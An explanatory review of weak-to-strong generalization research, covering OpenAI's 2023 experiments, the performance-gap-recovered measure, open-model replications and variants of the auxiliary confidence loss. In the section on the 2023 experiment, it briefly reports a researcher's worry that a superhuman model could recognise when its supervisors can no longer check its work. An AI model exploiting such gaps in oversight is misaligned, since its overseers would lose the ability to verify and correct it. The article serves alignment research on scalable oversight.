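# Weak-to-strong generalization: how the 2023 results held up in later tests

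## The 2023 experiment and how its gains were measured

In machine learning, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels produced by a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers at OpenAI named the effect in December 2023 and measured it in a large set of experiments with language models. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this safety problem in advance, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

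### The supervision problem and the analogy

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. RLHF therefore depends on raters who can tell good responses from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The reviewer's ratings would contain mistakes, and the model would be trained on them.

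A model trained this way might learn to reproduce the reviewer's judgment, because the training objective rewards it for matching the labels, errors included. But a model that can write complicated code has probably also picked up some ability to tell whether code follows instructions during pretraining (its initial training on a very large body of text). In that case the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the task calls for, a process researchers call elicitation, and even flawed labels might do that well enough.

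To find out which of these happens, Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. Jan Leike, a co-author of the study, explained in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the labels should eventually come from people rather than the small model. People would answer the questions they can, so that a model could extend the concept of a true answer to questions they can't.

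### The experiment step by step

The procedure needs a task with known correct answers and two base models, one small and one large, that have been pretrained but not trained further as assistants. Researchers first finetune the small model, which means training it further on examples of the task, using correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on examples it did not see in training are the weak labels. The researchers then finetune the large model, called the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with ideal supervision. All three finetuned models take the same test, which the researchers mark against the correct answers.

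"Strong" here refers to what a model gained from pretraining, not to how well it does the task at the start. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran the same procedure on 15 language datasets with 12 pairs of openly available models. Before any weak-to-strong training, the strong students averaged 75.1% accuracy and their finetuned supervisors averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the students averaged 82.5%.

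The last training run could not be done in the situation that the experiment imitates, because nobody has correct labels for questions that people cannot answer. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to measure their results, and checked against them many times while developing their methods. This risked tuning the methods to the test, so they kept GPT-4 (their largest model) and about half of the language tasks out of development. With real superhuman models, checking against correct labels would mostly be impossible. Leike called using the technique there a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan of taking it, partly because a superhuman model could recognize when its supervisors could no longer check its work.

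### Performance gap recovered

The study's main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% on the test, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points, and the student has closed 15 of them, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. PGR is 1 if the student reaches the ceiling and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Researchers also write PGR as a percentage, which here is 50%.

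A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment and pointed out that this makes weak-to-strong generalization an odd thing to train for, because success depends on the student not getting too good at predicting its own training labels.

PGR is a ratio and can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. A side experiment by Burns and colleagues on image recognition shows this. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise simple classifiers built on two more recent vision models.

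| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.50 |
| AlexNet supervising a ResNet-50 model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| AlexNet supervising a ViT-B/8 model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The ViT-B/8 student is the more accurate of the two image students, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. So if PGR falls as students get larger, the students may be getting less accurate, or they may just be improving more slowly than their ceilings.

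PGR is also unreliable when its denominator, the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) included a dataset of school mathematics problems on which one strong ceiling was only 7.4% accuracy. The gap there cannot exceed 7.4 points, so a one-point change in accuracy, easily within the noise of many tests, shifts PGR by at least 0.13. On two other datasets, the paper gives no PGR for one pair of models because the weak model outperformed the ceiling, which makes the measure invalid. On four of EleutherAI's 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, leaving no gap to recover. EleutherAI also computed PGR from a different score, based on how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those of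 Burns and colleagues.

The ceiling is also not a hard limit. Goel and colleagues found that students correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They took this as evidence that a supervisor can pass on knowledge that the strong model would not show even after training on correct labels. They estimated that a student with the combined abilities of both models would average 89.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for the usual ceiling. For the same students, their average accuracies give a PGR of about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

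PGR also doesn't show whether the student beats the same strong model finetuned only on the small set of correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. This matters in practice because those labels could have gone straight to the strong model. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which is based on this comparison. A student with a PGR of 0.5 could still do worse than the directly finetuned model. The intended use is different, because the supervisor is a person and no correct labels exist for the hard cases, but the comparison still affects how impressive a given result is.

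Even so, PGR has remained the field's common measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to raise it.

For language tasks, Burns and colleagues reported the median PGR across datasets, which can hide failures. If 12 of 22 datasets had a PGR of 0.8 and the other 10 had a PGR of 0, the median would still be 0.8. The study does include curves for each dataset, but it replaces the datasets' names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so readers can see that results varied but not which kinds of question went well. EleutherAI named its datasets and found that results differed strongly between them.

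### Three families of tasks

All the language models in the study were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not among them, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the study is a small member of the GPT-4 family with ability comparable to GPT-2's.

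The largest group of tasks came from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, logical inference and the sentiment of a text. Burns and colleagues turned each into a yes-or-no problem. For a multiple-choice science question, for example, the model sees the question with one candidate answer and predicts whether that answer is correct. They balanced the two classes, so that random guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other with soft labels, which are probabilities such as 0.7 rather than yes or no. To decide when to stop training the student, they checked its agreement with the supervisor's labels on a separate set of examples, so they trained the student without using the datasets' correct labels.

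The chess puzzles came from lichess.org. The model reads the game so far as a list of moves and has to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student, and a further 5,000 were used for testing. These labels are harder to learn from than those in the language tasks, because each gives only the move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability, without the probability itself, and the student has to produce a move instead of answering yes or no. The models had some relevant knowledge from pretraining data that included games by fairly strong players, though the moves in those games were not necessarily the best ones.

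For the third family, the team used OpenAI's private data for training ChatGPT's reward models. Each example consists of a conversation, two possible replies and a human rater's choice between them. A reward model scores each reply, and the difference between the scores is converted into a predicted probability that the rater prefers one over the other. RLHF then uses the model's scores to determine which behavior to reinforce. The supervisor again learned from half of the comparisons and labelled the rest. This family is the closest of the three to the problem that motivated the study, because a reward model stands in for human judgment in RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences and did not train an assistant with them.

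### What naive finetuning recovered

In the simplest version of the experiment, called naive finetuning, the student trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss (the quantity that training reduces). Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

Language tasks gave the best results. Median PGR was above 20% even when a very weak supervisor labelled data for a model with many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The study gives somewhat inconsistent figures for its most prominent case, in which a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. Its introduction puts naive recovery at about half of the gap, while a later passage gives a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.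 The study's best-known improvement, an auxiliary confidence loss that raised PGR to nearly 80%, is measured from the lower figure and would be smaller if measured from the higher one.

Results on chess were more mixed. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. The accuracy figures suggest a real failure, not just the effect of a rising ceiling, which can lower PGR by itself, as the image experiment shows. With the smallest supervisors, test accuracy stayed roughly flat as students got larger, so the larger models' extra capability went unused. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning.

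Reward modeling had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 70%, a PGR of 10% would put the student at 61%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its plain form "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. They changed "will likely" to "may" in the version published at a machine-learning conference the following summer (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). The softer wording fits the evidence better. The three task families differ in their data, the form of their labels, the length of training and the rule for stopping it, so the experiment cannot show which feature of preference data made the student do so poorly. Burns and colleagues listed the contrast with language tasks among their open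 questions.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

In the chess experiments, students learned well from supervisors slightly smaller than themselves and badly from much smaller ones, which suggested that crossing a large gap in several small steps might help. This is an old idea in AI safety, where the hope is that people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align the next one, and so on.

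Burns and colleagues also trained students on chess puzzles through a chain of models of increasing size. The smallest model labels puzzles for the second, which trains on them and then labels a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for the third, and so on. Each chain had two intermediate models between the smallest model and the full-size student, which made three rounds of weak-to-strong training. Performance gap recovered (PGR) improved, most of all for the largest students. Accuracy also kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had leveled off when students trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

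In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modeling. The paper's explanation is that bootstrapping helps where large gaps between supervisor and student do more harm than small ones, as in chess. On language tasks and reward modeling, PGR had stayed about the same or increased as the gap widened, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap into smaller steps. The explanation is plausible but rests on three task families, only one of which was fully tested. It also makes bootstrapping less reassuring as a plan for superhuman models, since results on reward modeling were poor at every step size and combining poor steps would not produce a good result.

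### The claims left for others to test

Burns and colleagues said that none of their methods worked consistently in all settings, and they presented them as proofs of concept rather than techniques ready for use. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the study, reported that the confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT preference data. An extra round of finetuning on the text of the conversations helped there, but most of the gap remained.

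OpenAI released code for running similar experiments and announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman systems. Outside researchers could not repeat the original study exactly, because the preference data and base models were private, but they could test its claims on other models and data. The most basic claim is that a strong student outperforms its weak supervisor across many tasks, without special methods. A more ambitious claim is that a small change to the loss can recover most of the performance otherwise lost by training on weak labels, at least on language tasks with a large gap between the models. The discouraging result on reward models needed testing just as much, because it came from a single private dataset and concerned the task most important to the case for supervising superhuman models.

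## Repeating the experiment with open models and new classification tasks

EleutherAI repeated the original experiment most closely, keeping the public language datasets and most of the procedure but replacing the private GPT-4 models with downloadable ones. Later studies tried more pairs of models, and some tested new tasks, such as detecting unsafe requests or recognizing images.

### EleutherAI's repetition

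The supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. EleutherAI used the 22 original datasets and added two more. It ran one of the originals, the science questions in SciQ, both with and without supporting text, which brought the total to 25.

The researchers split each dataset much as in the original experiment, and again used weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. They finetuned the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones.

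EleutherAI measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) instead of accuracy, which depends on the score a classifier uses as the cutoff between yes and no. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a cutoff. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a supervisor gives every positive example a score of 0.4 and every negative one 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, it labels everything negative and is 50% accurate on balanced data, but its ROC AUC is 1. A student that only added 0.2 to each score would be 100% accurate and seem much better than its supervisor, even though its ROC AUC would be the same.

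PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. On the other four, OpenBookQA and three sets of ethics questions, near-perfect scores left no gap to recover. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models. EleutherAI's standard training included a form of the auxiliary confidence loss, so it was not strictly naive finetuning. However, the added term made little difference at this scale and probably does not explain the result.

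### Attempts to improve on ordinary training

EleutherAI suggested that the student succeeds because pretraining has made the correct concept easier for it to learn, even though the supervisor's shortcuts fit the weak labels better. In Bayesian terms, the student has a strong prior for the right answer, and the training data are not enough to overturn it. If so, methods that keep the student closer to its starting point should improve its performance.

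One such method was to have the trained student relabel its training examples, then train a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. When the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the new labels are better than the old ones, and a copy that imitated them perfectly would be no less accurate than the first student. EleutherAI ran this cycle twice and found no consistent improvement.

The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. A simple classifier should pick up patterns that are prominent in the activations and miss the finer quirks of the weak labels. One kind of probe was a logistic regression, and the other labelled each example according to its 50 nearest neighbors. EleutherAI used the probes' predictions directly and also had the probes relabel the training data for a new student. It also used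 the probes to find suspect labels, dropping the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most with the supervisor.

All three uses gave poor results compared with ordinary training. A probe occasionally beat the student on a single dataset, but on others its PGR was extremely low, and changing the layer or the probe's settings did not help. The failure of filtering agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The probe results are harder to reconcile with their work, because they found that linear probes followed the same trends as full finetuning, at somewhat lower accuracy. However, their supervisors were also probes, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

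### Whether ordinary training already reaches the limit

EleutherAI took these failures as a sign that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of the tasks. This evidence is indirect, since the interventions may simply have been bad. A better check is to compare the students with the strong ceiling, which is the same model's performance when trained on correct labels. If students already showed everything they knew, they should come close to that ceiling, and PGR should be near 1. EleutherAI's results varied strongly between datasets, so PGR cannot have been near 1 on all of them.

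*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which used EleutherAI's code, also suggests that students leave some of their knowledge unused, although the ceiling may be too high a standard if correct labels teach a model new things as well as eliciting what it already knows. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students were correct 71.9% of the time. They missed the rest, although the same pretrained model could answer those questions after training on correct labels. Some of these misses are noise, since retraining a model on a different half of the data changed about 10% of its predictions.

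Later methods have also recovered much more of the performance gap than ordinary training did. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raised PGR from 0.51 to 0.90, and accuracy from 62.4% to 72.9%, for a pair of DeepSeek models on school mathematics problems. Its largest increase in PGR, from 0.07 to 1.21 when Llama 3 8B supervised the 70B version, came from an accuracy gain of only 6.3 points, which implies that supervisor and ceiling were less than 6 points apart. These models wrote out solutions instead of classifying answers, so the results are only loosely comparable with EleutherAI's. Still, EleutherAI's conclusion holds at best for its own tasks and models, and the team warned that its negative results might not carry over to larger models.

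### More model pairs, and the spread between datasets

In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel and colleagues paired each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, again using the confidence loss. Averaged over the 12 pairs, students outperformed their supervisors across the 15 datasets, with an overall PGR of about 0.46.

That average leaves out some failures. The researchers also tried other small supervisors, but removed them from the analysis after training on their labels made the student less accurate than before on some tasks. They also dropped HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60%, not far above guessing. PGR does not show the first kind of failure, because the student's accuracy is measured against its supervisor's and not against its own accuracy before training.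 A student that falls from 80% to 75% under a 70% supervisor still has a positive PGR, even though training made it less accurate.

Students improved more over their starting accuracy on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of the two models' mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the models, so differing mistakes explain only part of the variation.

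Many later papers, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), run naive finetuning as a baseline for new methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) ran it on seven combinations of models and text data. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews and answering medical exam questions. In five of the seven combinations, the supervisor had learned from a different source than the one it labelled, either reviews by other people or Indian exams instead of American ones.

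| Task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, same source | Llama 1B, 8B | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 0.31 |
| Reviews, same source | Qwen 0.5B, 7B | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 0.53 |
| Reviews, new source | Llama 1B, 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 0.11 |
| Reviews, new source | Qwen 0.5B, 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 0.30 |
| Reviews, new source | Qwen 0.5B, 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 0.50 |
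| Medical exams, new source | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 0.18 |
| Medical exams, new source | Qwen 0.5B, Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 0.18 |

Every student beat its supervisor, but often by less than a percentage point. The highest PGR, 0.53, corresponds to a gain of 0.9 points, because supervisor and ceiling were less than two points apart. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's gain of 4.6 points is more convincing. On the medical questions, the supervisor was about as accurate as random guessing among four options, so its labels carried little information. Differences between the same-source and new-source rows may partly reflect training set size, since the students in the new-source runs had more examples.

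### Safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

The original language tasks were mostly standard academic tests. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used tasks closer to what developers want from a safe assistant, but tested only very small models from 2018 and 2019.

In the safety task, the smallest version of GPT-2 supervised the medium-sized one in telling unsafe requests from safe ones. The dataset contained 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe requests. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 0.18. The researchers then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and combined their votes. This raised the supervisors' score to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, so the student's lead shrank slightly and PGR fell to 0.17.

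The toxicity test paired GPT-1 with GPT-2. Models continued a piece of text, and an automatic tool rated how toxic the continuation was. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. Their formula gives 0.63, which would make this their best result. However, this PGR doesn't measure the quality of the text. Some of the student's sample continuations are close to gibberish, and nonsense can easily get a low toxicity rating.

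The legal reasoning task was to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student again did better than its supervisor, but this was only one of the benchmark's 162 tasks. The pilot study extends the basic effect to safety-related material, but it used a single pair of tiny models per task, so its results are little help in estimating how large the effect would be in a modern system.

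### Image classification

Burns and colleagues had included an image experiment partly because the text used to pretrain language models already includes examples of people doing many of the language test tasks well. The two image students, both DINO models, had been trained only on unlabelled pictures. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and the researchers used those labels to train a linear classifier on each student's fixed internal representations.

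Jeon and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 and got a PGR of 0.74 instead of 0.58 for the ResNet-50 student, and about 0.61 instead of 0.42 for the ViT-B/8 student. They searched systematically for good learning rates and training lengths, which may explain the improvement. The ViT-B/8 student reached 66.8% accuracy, compared with 64.2% in the original, while its ceiling hardly changed. The ResNet-50 change is smaller than it looks, because most of the rise in PGR comes from an increase of about 1.3 points in the student's accuracy.

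The effect largely disappeared when the supervisor had to label unfamiliar kinds of images. Jeon and colleagues tried 19 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow, and on 11 of them the student did worse than its supervisor, AlexNet. Some of these cases were nearly hopeless, since AlexNet recognized only about 4% of images with one type of noise. But the student also did poorly on three practical datasets where the supervisor was far from useless. With photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, the student gained 3.0 points over its supervisor, out of a gap of 51. With tissue slides from a new hospital it gained 0.9 points out of 31, and with satellite images from a different period it lost half a point. A method that learned how much to trust each of three supervisors raised average PGR on these datasets only from 0.02 to 0.16. These failures matter more for the original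 question than the higher scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures, because people supervising a superhuman system would probably face unfamiliar cases too.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, tested a wider range of image models. When a ResNet50 with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet supervised the larger ViT-B, the student reached 82.3% with ordinary training, against a ceiling of 83.5%, for a PGR of about 0.62. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, five other pairs had PGRs between 0.48 and 0.84. Students trained only on the supervisor's labels stayed below the ceiling. The paper claims that weak supervision can beat finetuning the strong model on the whole correctly labelled dataset, but the runs behind that claim used the correct labels as well as the supervisor's.

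The CIFAR-100 results are also less comparable than they seem. Guo and colleagues used knowledge distillation, an older technique in which one model learns from another's outputs. In distillation, the supervisor usually labels the same images it trained on, where it makes far fewer mistakes than on new images. A student can then beat the supervisor's test score simply because the labels it learned from were more accurate than the supervisor's predictions on the test images.

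### What limits comparison with the original

It is risky to compare PGRs from these studies with those of Burns and colleagues because the procedures differed. ROC AUC and accuracy can give different PGRs for the same student. PGR also depends on when training stops. In the original language experiments, stopping when the student did best on the correct labels gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping based on the weak labels, and 15 points higher than training to the end. Burns and colleagues trained for at most two passes through the data and EleutherAI for at most three, and they used different measures of agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop.

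Low-rank finetuning probably did not inflate the later results, since Burns and colleagues saw no improvement when they tried it as a way to keep students from imitating their supervisors. The choice of models may have inflated them. The original models shared an architecture and pretraining data, whereas EleutherAI's supervisor and student came from different companies. Models with different training histories may make less similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found larger gains where mistakes were less similar.

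The repetitions differ from the original study most in scale. The original models spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Under EleutherAI's assumption that compute grows with the square of a model's size, its student used about 250 times as much compute as its supervisor. Jeon and colleagues' largest student had 140 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which would be a 20,000-fold difference in compute under the same assumption. The true figure is probably lower, because developers now train small models on much more text than the assumption implies. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), which used models from the GPT-2 family, combining several weak models made the supervision more accurate, but the largest students did not improve when the supervisors were very small. These repetitions therefore support the basic effect over small and moderate gaps between supervisor and student,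 but do not test the much larger gap at which Burns and colleagues reported the greatest benefit from their confidence loss.

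## Varying the auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning trains the student to match every weak label, including the wrong ones. The auxiliary confidence loss reduces this imitation by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. It produced the largest improvement in the 2023 study. Later researchers have tried it on other models, changed its form and compared it with other losses.

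### How the loss works

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. In naive finetuning, the target is the weak label. The confidence loss keeps cross-entropy but uses a mixture as the target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded prediction

The rounded prediction is the student's own current answer. It is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much that answer counts. Suppose that α and the threshold are both 0.5, and that the correct answer to two questions is yes:

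| | Weak label | Student's prediction | Rounded prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Supervisor right, student wrong | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.35 |

Naive finetuning would pull the student that predicts 0.8 down to 0.3, changing its answer from yes to no. The mixed target pulls it only to 0.65, so it becomes less certain but keeps the right answer. The same formula can also reinforce a wrong answer. Naive finetuning would correct the student that predicts 0.4 by pulling it up to 0.7, but the mixed target of 0.35 makes it slightly more certain of its mistake.

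With α at 0.5, the target favors the student's answer whenever the student and supervisor disagree, unless the weak label is exactly 0 or 1. With α at 0.2, it does so only if the weak label is between 0.375 and 0.625, meaning the supervisor was unsure. Burns and colleagues started training with α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first 20% of the run, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore learns the task from the weak labels before its own answers, which may be little better than guesses at first, begin to affect the target.

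The threshold also changes during training. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the student's predictions in each batch of examples were above it. Suppose the student predicts 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for four examples. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would round all four to 1 and reward the student for answering yes to everything, while the adaptive threshold rounds the two lowest to 0. This assumes that half of the correct answers are yes, which was true because the researchers had balanced the datasets. The adaptive threshold made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases. Burns and colleagues considered it practical only for classification with few classes. Confidence losses gave poor results when the researchers left out the balancing or when one class was much more common than the other.

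### The original gain and its exceptions

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, students recovered almost the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors.

The training curves suggest why. When the gap between the models was large, naively trained students often became less accurate late in training because they overfitted to the weak labels. Stopping each run when the student did best on the correct labels would have added about 15 points to PGR with naive finetuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, because students trained with that loss overfitted less. They also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

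Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. The loss also helped little or did some harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels. Its benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The loss did not help on ChatGPT preference data, as OpenAI's announcement had said.

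Burns and colleagues tried simpler ways of making the student confident, such as penalizing predictions close to 0.5. These looked useful in preliminary tests with linear probes but generally did worse than the main loss in full finetuning. A standard loss for training on noisy labels brought no improvement over cross-entropy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these alternatives because the researchers had not tuned them carefully.

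### EleutherAI's test on 21 datasets

When EleutherAI repeated the experiment, it compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy. It kept α at 0.5 and set the threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

EleutherAI's two statistical tests gave weaker evidence for the auxiliary loss than the count of 16 gains and five declines does. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the loss made no real difference, and researchers usually want it to be below .05. The test of the average effect gave .135, and the test based on the ranks of the differences gave .079. Counting only gains and declines would give about .013, the probability of getting 16 or more heads in 21 coin tosses. The two published tests also take the size of each difference into account, so their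 weaker results suggest that the five declines tended to be larger than the 16 gains. On a new dataset, the method would probably give a small benefit, with some risk of a larger decline.

EleutherAI pointed out that the original study had also found little effect at this scale, where the study's curves for naive finetuning and the confidence loss are close together. EleutherAI estimated that its student used roughly one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, based on assumptions about model size and compute that included 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4. EleutherAI's result therefore agrees with the 2023 study where the two overlap and does not refute the claim about very large gaps.

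EleutherAI also tested two variants. One uses the student's unrounded prediction, which turns the added term into a penalty on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The other, the confidence-window loss, applies ordinary cross-entropy only to examples on which the student is still unsure. The cutoff is the typical confidence of the weak labels. If those labels typically lie 0.2 from 0.5, training skips an example on which the student predicts 0.8, so a wrong weak label cannot change that answer. Training still includes an example on which the student predicts 0.4, where a correct label can fix the answer. This seems to avoid the main weakness of the confidence loss, provided that the student's confident answers are mostly right. But neither variant was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

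### Alternative losses

Several other losses also try to keep the student from following weak labels too closely, but they treat disagreements differently.

The product loss, which comes from the original study, multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. In effect, the target favors the more confident model's answer. For a weak label of 0.3 and a student's prediction of 0.8, the target is 0.63, close to the confidence loss's 0.65. For a weak label of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.4, the target is 0.61, which corrects the student's mistake, whereas the confidence loss gives 0.35. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues saw consistent gains on two language tasks, but the product loss did worse than their main confidence loss. They thought it might be adapted to text generation because it needs no batch-wide threshold.

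Guo and colleagues designed the adaptive loss for image models. For each example, it adjusts the balance between the weak label and the student's own answer based on how much soft and rounded labels differ.

Reverse KL changes how the loss measures disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Naive finetuning is equivalent to minimizing the forward version:

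forward KL = sum over answers of weak × log(weak / student)

reverse KL = sum over answers of student × log(student / weak)

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the label exactly, but they penalize mismatches differently. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.99 and the student gives 0.5, the penalty is 0.64 under forward KL and 1.61 under reverse KL. If the supervisor gives 0.6 and the student gives 0.9, the penalty is 0.31 under forward KL and 0.23 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the student more than forward KL does for departing from the supervisor's confident labels, and less for departing from its uncertain ones.

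Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argued that reverse KL suits weak supervision because it gives less influence to the supervisor's probabilities for the less likely classes. With a good image classifier, those probabilities might teach a student something useful, such as that a cat looks more like a tiger than like a dog. With a weak supervisor, they may be mostly noise. The argument is about tasks with many classes, but the researchers tested it on problems with only two.

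The Jensen–Shannon loss is the mean of two KL divergences, that of the weak label and that of the student's prediction, each measured from the average of the two. It never exceeds about 0.69, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single badly wrong label cannot dominate training. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it and several related measures in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*.

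### The losses compared on three datasets

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared all of these losses on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA). The student was Qwen-14B, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The table gives PGR in percent, with the paper's selective method in the last row.

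| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
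| Selective method | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases. It made no difference on CosmosQA with the Qwen supervisor, and on BoolQ with GPT-2 it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% with naive finetuning to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. The product loss also failed on BoolQ with GPT-2, even though it can correct a student that is wrong but unsure. Reverse KL never matched the confidence loss on SciQ, but it was the only alternative loss that improved on naive finetuning in all six cases. The adaptive loss, which was designed for images, did not transfer well to these questions and did worse than naive finetuning in four cases.

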